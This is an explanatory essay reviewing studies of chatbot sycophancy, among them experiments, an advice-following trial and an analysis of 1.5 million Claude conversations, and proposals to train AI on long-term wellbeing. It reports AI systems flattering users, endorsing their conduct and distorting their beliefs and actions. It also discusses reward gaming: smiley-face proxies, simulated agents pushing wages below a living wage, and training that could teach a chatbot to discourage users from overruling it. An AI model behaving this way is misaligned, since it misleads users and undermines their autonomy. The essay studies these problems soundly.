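| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The agreeable replies scored higher on everything a company would normally ask about, but they left people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. The Decoder reported that one conversation cut people's willingness to make amends by up to 28%, but that figure comes from an imagined quarrel. The drop was about 10% when people discussed their own quarrels.

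Unequal spacing between the points on the scales is unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis using only the order of the answers.

Making the chatbot sound colder would probably not help, because tone made no reliable difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Labelling replies as written by a human or an AI made no difference to these either, although people gave higher ratings to replies they thought a human had written. Someone may believe that they discount what a chatbot tells them and still come away surer of themselves.

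The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain their effect. Participants often described them as objective or fair, and in the experiment that varied the source, the effect was stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective. Ruth would probably allow for bias if her mother told her she had done nothing wrong, but she may take the same words from a chatbot as a neutral judgment.

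The experiments had no neutral group. Half the participants had their conduct endorsed and half had it criticised, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The results also don't show whether Ruth would be better off asking no one.

Making amends may not have been good for everyone. In the imagined quarrels, a crowd of voters had at least judged that the participant should apologise. In the real ones, the researchers had only the participant's account, and some participants had presumably been wronged. Someone whose partner bullies them may be better off with a chatbot that takes their side. The more realistic experiment therefore has weaker evidence about who ought to have apologised.

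Straight after the conversation, the researchers asked people what they intended to do. They came closer to measuring behaviour when they analysed the letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreeable ones. But this analysis was exploratory, and apologising in a letter written for researchers is much easier than apologising to the other person directly.

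Cheng told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. This is reasonable for someone who consults a chatbot after every argument, but a study of a single conversation can't test it.

### Which people should a chatbot resemble?

In July 2026 *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal link between how developers train models and how people then behave, and calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" (quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026).

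In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison for a chatbot, because people use chatbots as advisers, neutral outsiders, editors and assistants, often all in one, and expect a different amount of agreement from each role.

This matters for the 49%. If Ruth asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a message to Daniel, it would be odd for it to tell her that she should apologise. People who vote on a forum for judging others may also be harsher than her friends would be. The researchers checked their Reddit results against the judgements of paid online workers and found that they held up, but those workers were also strangers to Ruth.

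This problem affects the experiments much less, because they compare two randomly assigned groups and don't depend on how often humans agree with one another. Even if the forum is too harsh for the 49% to be a fair measure, the people who got agreement were still less willing to apologise.

### Taking the advice

People don't always do what they intend to do, so for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues contacted people two to three weeks after a conversation and asked what they had done. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

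In July 2025, researchers recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a 20-minute conversation with one of nine versions of GPT-4o. Eight versions gave advice on the chosen topic and differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete steps, or included the person's details. The ninth, the control, talked to people about their hobbies. About 95% of participants returned for a second session.

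Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it. The chatbot also gave the hobby group advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it. Giving the chatbot people's personal details raised the share who said they had followed personal advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not much more cautious when more was at risk, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

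The researchers measured wellbeing with ten questionnaires on subjects including depression, anxiety, sleep, mood, work and social life, and combined the answers into a single score. The score accounted for only 27% of the variation in the answers, so it leaves out much of how people's lives differ. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. This is a small difference, since scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1. Discussing a problem for 20 minutes is also understandably less cheering than discussing a hobby. By the second session the gap had shrunk to 0.02 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

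Symptoms of depression or anxiety clearly worsened for about 6% to 8% of people in every version. The averages therefore don't seem to hide a group of people whom the advice harmed.

At the second session, people also rated on a five-point scale whether the advice had made them feel better. The advice group and the hobby group gave similar ratings. On this question, approval and wellbeing agreed, since neither favoured personal advice over a chat about hobbies. The high rate of advice-taking shows that the chatbot influenced people. A company that judged its chatbot by how often people followed its suggestions would conclude that personal advice was the more valuable service, which the wellbeing scores do not support.

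People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't, and rated its effect on them about one point higher. Participants who followed advice about their hobbies gained at least as much. Following advice on any subject may do people good, or people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it. The researchers did not assign people to follow or ignore advice, so they can't separate these explanations.

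The trial is a weak test of whether following advice helps, because many people in the hobby group followed advice too. The share of people who followed advice was only 16 percentage points higher in the advice group. If following advice of either kind raised wellbeing by 0.11, the advice group's average would therefore be only about 0.02 higher (0.16 × 0.11). The estimated difference was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

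The trial also had no group that didn't talk to a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the two kinds of conversation were equally useful or equally useless. Ruth might reasonably prefer a conversation about her career to one about gardening even if both leave her equally happy, because she wants to sort out her career.

The results apply to one short conversation with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, released almost a year before the flattering April update. Overall, the chatbot's sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice. When the researchers looked separately at different kinds of sycophancy, people were more likely to follow advice if the chatbot had flattered them or sought their approval. The researchers ran that analysis after seeing the data, so the result is tentative and needs to be tested in another study.

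The trial also shows how hard it is to judge advice without asking the user. The researchers trained a filter to block harmful replies, using ratings from clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. Agreement among these experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers discarded the least consistent raters and the replies on which raters disagreed most. The filter blocked very little, as only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially contained harmful advice, but that figure depends on experts who often disagreed about what was harmful.

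### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that people had started themselves, not at researchers' request as in these experiments. It used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work at Anthropic, also led the 2023 study of why human feedback rewards flattery.

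Sharma and colleagues define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose Ruth asks Claude about her missed promotion. Claude distorts her beliefs if it wrongly persuades her that the panel plotted against her. It distorts her value judgements if it calls her manager a narcissist and she adopts that verdict in place of her own. It distorts her actions if it writes a furious email that she would never have written herself and she sends it unchanged.

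This definition is demanding and has little to do with mood, so Ruth could be disempowered and still be delighted. It also allows for sensible reliance on others, because someone who defers to a good doctor won't necessarily form false beliefs or do anything they would regret.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. They rated each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, a moderate case might involve a user who regularly asks whether they are a good person, and a severe case might involve a user who trusts only the AI for ethical guidance. For beliefs, a severe case might involve the AI confirming a delusion about a government plot.

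AI models, not people, read the 1.5 million conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical work, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. In tests, the first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and more than 95% of the larger model's ratings came within one level of a human's. That standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe".

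Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use.

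When the AI risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was usually by agreeing with what they already thought, and much less often by making things up. Most of these users asked for confirmation and built on it as the AI gave it. In the conversations about values and actions, people often asked the AI to judge someone in their lives or give them the exact words of a message, and accepted its answer.

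Some conversations also had signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes had ended a relationship or confronted someone because of it. In 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their values, such as by sending a partner a message that the AI had drafted and regretting it at once. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. But the researchers could not follow users outside the transcripts, so some who said they had sent a message may not have done so.

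### What people rated highly

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had tapped thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues classified these conversations in the same way and compared the share of positive ratings.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. The results were more mixed when users seemed to have come to harm. The share was much lower than average when they appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own, but still higher than average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

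The study compared ratings of different conversations, so it doesn't show that people enjoyed bad advice and then changed their minds. The low ratings are also partly a result of how the researchers detected harm. They often identified a distorted action by the user's expression of regret, and people who are expressing regret tend to tap thumbs-down. The finding about false beliefs is more informative because people who have adopted one usually don't know it, so someone like Ruth would have no reason to mark down a chatbot that had convinced her of a plot.

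People choose whether to rate a conversation, so ratings can differ between topics even when satisfaction doesn't. Suppose 70% of users are happy with their conversations, whether about code or a break-up. With code, 1% of happy users and 3% of unhappy users leave a rating, since a bug is annoying enough to report. Every thousand conversations then produce 7 thumbs-up and 9 thumbs-down, so 44% of ratings are positive. With break-ups, 2% of both groups leave a rating, which gives 14 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, or 70% positive.

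The researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, so differences in subject can't explain the whole result. But people who want to be told they are right may also be more likely to thank a chatbot than others who discuss the same subject. The proportion of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, and the researchers can't say how much of the rise came from changes in the model, in its users or in who left ratings. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

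Cheng's experiments fill part of that gap because they randomly assigned people to agreeable or critical replies, and the agreeable replies got better ratings. Sharma's data suggest that something similar happens when people bring their own problems to a chatbot outside a study.

Users' preference for disempowering replies doesn't necessarily carry over to the model. Sharma and colleagues created 360 prompts meant to elicit such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the answers that scored highest with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking the best from a larger number of answers didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. The reward model didn't favour these replies, as users' thumbs ratings seemed to, but it didn't select against them either. The model that classified the answers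 sometimes gave very similar replies different labels, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

### Where approval is still a good guide

The studies all show that people can like, trust or act on an AI's advice without being better off for it. They give much less support to the claim that what people like is generally bad for them. Only Cheng's experiments show that the reply people preferred caused a worse result on another measure, which was their intention to make amends. Luettgau's trial found no lasting harm from personal advice, and most conversations in Sharma's data had no problems.

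Approval is probably most reliable as a measure of benefit where people can judge success immediately, as Anderson and colleagues accept. In software development, which accounted for much of Claude's use but little of its disempowerment potential, people can often run the code to see whether it works, and a chatbot's praise doesn't change the result.

A thumbs-down is also useful, for the reason OpenAI gave, but a company can't assume its chatbot's other messages went well just because nobody complained about them.

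It also helps to ask later. Luettgau's participants had two to three weeks to try the advice before they said whether it had made them feel better, and what they said was consistent with their questionnaire answers. A month after sending that furious email, Ruth could probably say whether it had been a mistake. Asking later wouldn't help if the chatbot had convinced her that the panel plotted against her, because she would still be grateful for the warning. A month after the house move, she might also be content with a chatbot that had talked her out of apologising, and the company would learn what harm that had done only if it asked Daniel.

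## Proposals to train AI for wellbeing itself

Researchers have suggested several replacements for thumbs-up ratings in training chatbots, including people's expressions of happiness, a formula based on how they spend their time, separate scores for different parts of life, and answers people give weeks later. Each is closer to what we care about than approval is, but it is still a proxy, and a system trained on it may learn unwelcome ways to raise the score.

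### Rewarding smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made one of the earliest proposals of this kind. He expected machines to become far more capable than people and wanted them to learn whatever behaviour made people happy. A built-in program would recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, so a smile would be a reward and a frown a penalty.

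Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that the machine would work towards anything the program accepted as a happy face. He asked whether a powerful enough machine would cover the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", which would be much easier to produce in bulk than happy people. He also pointed out that the design would seem to work at first, because a machine too weak to replace people has to please them to get smiles. Years of good behaviour would therefore reveal little about what it would do with more power.

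Hibbard (2006) replied to Yudkowsky that anyone able to build a super-intelligence could also build a program that reads expressions more accurately than any living person, and that molecular pictures would not fool it. He complained that Yudkowsky had criticised a failed army neural network, which Hibbard had never suggested using.

This is a fair answer to the example of the pictures. But developers can test a recogniser only on the faces and objects they have, and the machine would search for new ones that the recogniser accepts by mistake. A more capable machine searches better, so the recogniser has to improve as fast as the machine.

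A drug could keep Ruth smiling, and even a perfect recogniser would count her smile because it would be on a real human face. Hibbard expected his machines to predict the long-term effects of their actions, which would steer them away from pleasures that end in misery but not from a drug that worked for life.

In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?* (2022), Hume AI's founder, Cowen, argues that developers could train the algorithms in ordinary products to treat people's expressions as signs that something went right or wrong. A social media feed would then treat anger as a problem instead of as engagement, and an assistant would learn from its mistake when it detected exasperation in a user's voice.

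Expressions of emotion could work well as complaints about an assistant. If Ruth sounds exasperated when the assistant gives her the wrong train time for the third time, the assistant is almost certainly to blame. Her expressions are a worse guide to the assistant's performance when the conversation is about something painful. If the chatbot asks what the panel said about her promotion, she may sound sadder, and if it asks about her holiday, she will probably sound more cheerful. A chatbot trained to brighten her voice would learn to ask about the holiday. Software that read her emotions more accurately wouldn't solve this, since Ruth really would be more cheerful.

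### Calculating wellbeing from hours

Ruth's time is easier to measure than her mood. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a formula that regulators could use to decide how much automation an economy should accept. It multiplies three numbers: agency (whether people have jobs, adequate pay and control of their time), wellbeing, and economic stability. Wellbeing, W, depends only on hours:

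W = ((f + αh) / f)^μ × ((r + βh) / r)^ν

Here f and r are the weekly hours a person spent on family and rest before automation, and h is the number of working hours automation takes over. A share α of those hours goes to family and a share β to rest. W is 1 if nothing changes, and the exponents μ and ν set how much each kind of time matters. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function and use it mostly to describe how labour and capital combine in production.

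Kandasamy starts from 7 hours of family time and 8 of rest across the five working days, and sets both exponents at 0.5. Suppose software takes over 20 of Ruth's 40 working hours. In his middle scenario, inspired by Canada, family and rest each get 35% of the freed time, or 7 hours. Her family time rises from 7 hours to 14 and her rest from 8 to 15, so her wellbeing under the formula nearly doubles, with W = √(2 × 1.875), or about 1.94.

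If Ruth and her family spend all 14 hours quarrelling, W is still 1.94, because the formula doesn't depend on what happens during those hours. If they then agree to cut their time together to 3.5 hours, and her rest stays at 15, W halves to √(0.5 × 1.875), or 0.97, although everyone may be happier. The formula counts an evening with Daniel as rest at best.

The formula has some advantages. Kandasamy designed it for whole populations, and most families presumably don't spend their evenings quarrelling. National time-use surveys can supply the hours, so differences in how people use a 0–10 scale don't affect the result. He also cites research that time with family and leisure strongly predicts life satisfaction. But that link probably exists partly because people who get on well choose to spend time together, just as close couples choose to hug for longer, so extra hours at home after a cut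 in paid work may not raise life satisfaction as much.

The formula's other two parts, agency and stability, are supposed to prevent a high W from hiding a loss elsewhere. In Ruth's case, agency comes to about 0.72, wellbeing to 1.94 and stability to 0.98, which multiply to about 1.36. Kandasamy reports 1.37 and treats anything above 1 as an improvement on life before automation. He also recommends 20 hours of automation in this scenario. But by his own pay equation, wages at that level are about 28% lower than before and below the living wage, which he sets at 85% of the old wage. The formula penalises this, but the extra free time outweighs the penalty.

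Kandasamy also built a simulated economy in which three programs, representing government, industry and the population, learned by trial and error to raise the score. In the scenario based on the United States, they pushed automation to between 30 and 40 hours a week. The wellbeing term more than doubled, agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75, and the overall score reached 1.4 to 1.7. People had plenty of free time, but their wages had fallen below the living wage.

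The programs had done what the formula rewarded. Kandasamy concludes that a high score should not be enough, and that regulators should separately enforce a minimum share of freed hours that goes back to people. He also suggests that developers might one day use his formula to train language models, but his experiment is a good reason for them to hesitate, and he admits that somebody would have to choose the formula's settings.

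### Several scores and a minimum for each

A formula could include the quality of Ruth's family life as well as its quantity. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose scoring six dimensions of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. The planetary score concerns the state of the natural world, so the total measures more than how Ruth's own life is going. Their method combines questionnaires with records such as sickness absence, and separates the time people spend in a relationship from the support and closeness they get from it. Fourteen hours of quarrelling would raise the score for time and lower the score for quality.

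The total is a weighted sum. The weights add up to 1, and society is supposed to choose them. An intervention's "return on flourishing" is the change in the total divided by the intervention's cost. Suppose each dimension runs from 0 to 10 and has a weight of one sixth. After the software arrives, Ruth's physical, emotional and financial scores each rise by 2, and her relational score falls from 6 to 3. Her total still rises by 0.5, because the gains add up to 6, the loss is 3, and the net gain of 3 is multiplied by one sixth.

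Ruan and colleagues therefore add minimum levels. Employers should normally expand a system only if the total rises, no dimension drops below an agreed threshold, and no group of people suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under reasonable changes to the weights, and no feasible alternative should do better. With a threshold of 5 for relationships, Ruth's employer would not meet these conditions. In one of the paper's examples, AI raises a company's output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the work before using the system more widely.

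Thresholds protect people better than multiplication, which only penalised low wages in Kandasamy's simulation. They also require people to decide openly what they will not trade away. But somebody has to set six thresholds and measure six things, some of which are hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues warn that sickness absence can rise because people are less healthy or because they find it easier to take time off. They also list divorce rates as an indicator of relationships, but these can fall because marriages are happier or because unhappy couples can't afford to separate.

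They say the measure is not ready to serve as a reward signal, because nobody has validated it or calibrated the weights. But they sketch what such a signal might look like, R = αΠ + βF, where Π is profit or engagement, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. Training on that sum would undo much of their caution, because a large enough gain in profit could make up for any fall in flourishing. To prevent this, developers would have to build the thresholds into training as limits that no reward could outweigh.

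### Asking weeks later

Anderson and colleagues propose still using the user's own judgement but collecting it later. In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they call on AI companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Ordinary preference training would continue for tasks such as coding and summarising.

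Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. Days or weeks later, users who had agreed would answer questions about whether they regretted a decision, how clear they felt about it, and how much progress they had made towards their goals. Companies could add established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate the chatbot, and would use them to train it only after checking that they were a good enough guide.

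Suppose Ruth has started seeing someone who rarely replies to her messages. Every few days she asks a chatbot whether he has lost interest, and it says he is probably busy. Each answer is reasonable and comforting, so she would probably give each one a thumbs-up. After two months she may wish she had faced the question sooner. Her ratings of individual answers would not record that regret, but asking her at the end of the two months might reveal it.

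Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) make a similar case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, where "alignment myopia" means the focus on what users want at the moment. They review evidence that conversations people enjoy can gradually weaken their skills, relationships, emotional resilience and sense of control over their lives, but acknowledge that model training is only one of the causes.

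Ruan and colleagues describe a trial in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People with the more sycophantic chatbots were less satisfied with seeing others in person by the end and more likely to go back to the chatbot. A company would prefer the more sycophantic version if it counted return visits, but not if it asked people about their friendships after three weeks.

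Three weeks may still be too soon to detect other harms. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI. They became more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. A questionnaire after a month would probably have recorded mostly the gain. Some regrets also take longer to form. Ruth may regret a bad job within weeks, but it could take her ten years to regret not applying for a job, so a chatbot trained on regret after a month might learn to recommend caution.

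Calling a target "long-term" doesn't guarantee that it's better either. Denton and colleagues point out that social media companies moved from optimising for clicks to optimising for "long-term value", but mostly measured that value by whether people kept using the product. A person who can't stop using a product scores very well on that measure. OpenAI made a similar choice when it favoured the version of GPT-4o that brought users back each day.

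### Sharing one score among a thousand replies

Waiting a month for an answer about wellbeing also creates a technical difficulty. Suppose Ruth exchanges 1,000 messages with the chatbot in a month, and her life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7. Training needs to make the replies that helped her more probable, but her answer doesn't identify them. Perhaps one reply persuaded her to ring Daniel, 990 made no difference, and nine were bad advice that she ignored. Or her satisfaction may have risen because of a pay rise that had nothing to do with the chatbot. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

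The simplest method gives all 1,000 replies equal credit. This reinforces bad advice along with good, but the errors should even out over many users, because helpful replies will appear more often in months that go well. However, the method needs a lot of users. Suppose that encouraging people to ring a friend raises their monthly score by 0.05 points on average, and that scores vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% level, the company would need about 14,000 people who got the encouragement and 14,000 who didn't, and it would have to wait a month.

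Developers can learn much faster from thumbs-up ratings. In an invented example, a warmer opening line raises the share of positive ratings from 50% to 60%. The company needs only about 390 ratings of each version to detect the difference, which a popular chatbot could collect in minutes. This speed is why developers keep returning to quick ratings even when they know the drawbacks. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to make late outcomes more usable, which differ mostly in cost.

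The easiest proposal to carry out is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing. A reply might score well if it helps Ruth live with uncertainty, invites her to consider Daniel's side, or comforts her without endorsing what she did. Developers could apply this immediately, but they would be training on another proxy. A chatbot could learn to add "How might Daniel see it?" to every answer. Anderson and colleagues say researchers would first have to check these features against outcomes that matter.

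A method that takes more compute trains a second program to predict the final outcome from an unfinished conversation. The reward for each reply is the change in that prediction. Suppose the program first predicts that Ruth will answer 5 at the end of the month. It then predicts 5.2 after the first reply, 4.9 after a flattering one, and 5.6 after one that asks what the panel said, so the replies receive rewards of +0.2, −0.3 and +0.7. When Ruth answers 6, the method assigns the remaining +0.4 to the end of the conversation. The rewards add up to 1, the difference between her answer and the first prediction.

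Because of that sum, if the chatbot finds a trick that makes the program's predictions too optimistic, it gains extra reward at first but loses the same amount when Ruth's real answer arrives. Bad predictions therefore slow the training down without changing which behaviour earns the most reward in the end. This protection, which engineers call potential-based shaping, fails if Ruth never fills in the questionnaire, because the chatbot then keeps whatever it gained from the trick. People whose month went badly may be the least likely to reply.

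Even when everyone replies, the method can only make the chosen outcome easier to learn from. If people's answers after a month poorly reflect how their lives are going, the chatbot will learn to produce those answers more efficiently.

In the most expensive method, developers would collect months of each user's conversations, find out how things turned out, and train the chatbot to prefer histories that ended in greater clarity over those that ended with "I wish I'd seen it sooner". This avoids judging each reply separately, but it requires many people willing to be followed for a long time.

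Hibbard proposed a different solution in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, arguing that a machine could simulate the results of its actions. Real rewards may come long after the behaviour that earned them, but a simulated result can come soon after the simulated action. This requires an accurate model of Ruth, and the language models that predicted life satisfaction from survey profiles did worst for the least satisfied people.

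A company can also avoid the problem by comparing finished versions, as OpenAI did in its A/B tests. It could build two chatbots, randomly assign 20,000 volunteers to each, and ask everyone a month later how they were doing. It wouldn't need to know which of the 1,000 replies helped Ruth, because it would be choosing between whole chatbots. The comparison would reveal only differences large enough to distinguish from noise, though a company with millions of users could detect quite small ones. Choosing between two versions also gives a chatbot much less opportunity to exploit a flawed questionnaire than adjusting the chatbot in response to every answer would.

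### Evidence that a different target helps

The Flourish app was designed from the start to improve wellbeing. Its chatbot, Sunnie, has short conversations with users and recommends coping strategies from psychological research. Julie Cachia and colleagues tested the app in autumn 2024 for *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026). They randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions either to use it at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

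Students with the app reported more positive feelings, more resilience, a greater sense of belonging and less loneliness than students on the waiting list. The researchers call this "boosting". They also found "buffering" for mindfulness and flourishing, meaning that the app seems to have prevented a decline. For example, if students on the waiting list fell from 7 to 6.5 on some scale during the term while app users stayed at 7, the app would have helped even though its users' scores didn't change. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health*, a blog post that quotes the results, reasonably warns that a single study rarely settles anything, even if it is randomised.

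The trial is better evidence that the app helped than that its wellbeing target was the reason. Students on the waiting list had no app, so some of the benefit may have come from having something new to use, or from expecting it to work. All of the results were self-reported. When Luettgau and colleagues gave their comparison group a chatbot that talked about hobbies, personal advice had no lasting advantage. We don't know whether Sunnie would have helped more than an ordinary chatbot that students used twice a week. The designers also built their idea of wellbeing into the app in advance, which avoids the credit-assignment problem but doesn't test what would happen if a system learned from students' answers.

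*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compared targets more directly in an experiment on Twitter, now called X. The researchers asked each participant whether they valued each of roughly twenty posts, scoring a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1. They then ranked the posts by these scores and compared the result with Twitter's own feed, which ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks and replies.

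They also tried a version that took 0.5 off the score of any post expressing hostility towards a rival group. Suppose Ruth says she values an angry post about the party she votes against. Its score drops from 1 to 0.5, still above a polite post she doesn't care about. A hostile post she doesn't care about drops to −0.5, still above anything she said no to. The penalty therefore only decides the order of posts she values equally, and the new feed satisfies her stated preferences as well as before.

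This version contained less angry, partisan and hostile material than Twitter's feed, a chronological feed, or the feed ranked only by stated preferences. Milli and colleagues conclude that it achieved this without reinforcing bias towards people's own side. So in this case a company could reduce divisive content without overruling its users, by asking them what they valued and applying a second criterion where they had no preference.

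The researchers built these feeds from posts that people had already rated, rather than having people use the feeds for months. The experiment therefore shows that changing the target changes what people would see, but not that it makes their lives better. If posts that people say they value got more readers, some writers would also learn to produce posts that people feel they ought to value. A stated preference is still a form of approval, though probably a better one than a click, because it lets Ruth say that she didn't want the post she couldn't help reading.

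Neither study trained a chatbot on what people said weeks later, so they support Anderson's proposal only indirectly. But they show that developers have workable alternatives to engagement, which is enough to justify a trial.

### Who decides what is good for Ruth?

Anderson and colleagues compare the adviser they want to a parent who doesn't give in to every request for sweets, and to therapists and mentors. Ruth is an adult, however, and may not want a company to treat her like a child. Somebody at the company would also have to decide which answers count as a good outcome. If the questionnaire measures progress towards goals, a person who has happily given up on goals will score badly. Denton and colleagues argue that ideas of a good life differ between people and cultures, so they reject replacing people's immediate preferences with one fixed account of their welfare.

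Anderson and colleagues agree that the concern is real but propose safeguards. Ruth herself would turn on the mode, and she could overrule the chatbot, change her goals or turn the mode off at any time. When the chatbot disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or something she had said she wanted. Companies would publish what each mode was trained for. Anderson and colleagues admit that some paternalism would remain, because labels and default settings also steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to check those too.

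Following people for months could easily turn into surveillance. To address part of this privacy worry, Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. They add that companies already shape people's lives by training on engagement, usually without checking the results.

Letting users choose the mode is a good answer to the charge that the company is imposing its values, since a person who hires a strict running coach hasn't lost any freedom. But users can then leave the mode when they most need it. Suppose Ruth chooses a coaching mode on a calm Sunday because she knows she tends to blame other people. On Thursday she quarrels with Daniel, the AI asks what she might have done differently, and she switches to a mode that agrees with her. The company must either allow the switch, and let her be flattered when it can do harm, or prevent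 it and overrule an adult about her own friendship.

Ruth could settle this herself on the Sunday if the app let her set any later switch to take effect the next morning. The delay would then be her own rule, much like asking a friend to hide the cigarettes. It would not help people who never turn the mode on, and those who most enjoy being told they are right seem the least likely to turn it on.

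Training could also undermine the right to overrule the chatbot. If Ruth's outcomes are usually better when she follows its advice, training on those outcomes could teach the system to make her less likely to overrule it, perhaps by wording its explanations to worry her. Companies could prevent some of this by not training on conversations in which the user overruled the advice, and by tracking whether users do so less often after an update. A fall might mean that the advice had improved, so someone would have to read the conversations to tell which had happened.

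Her freedom to choose also doesn't cover Daniel, who never turned on any mode. Anderson and colleagues would rightly add limits on harm to other people, but the company would need a way to learn about that harm. Asking Daniel would reveal that Ruth had discussed him with a chatbot.
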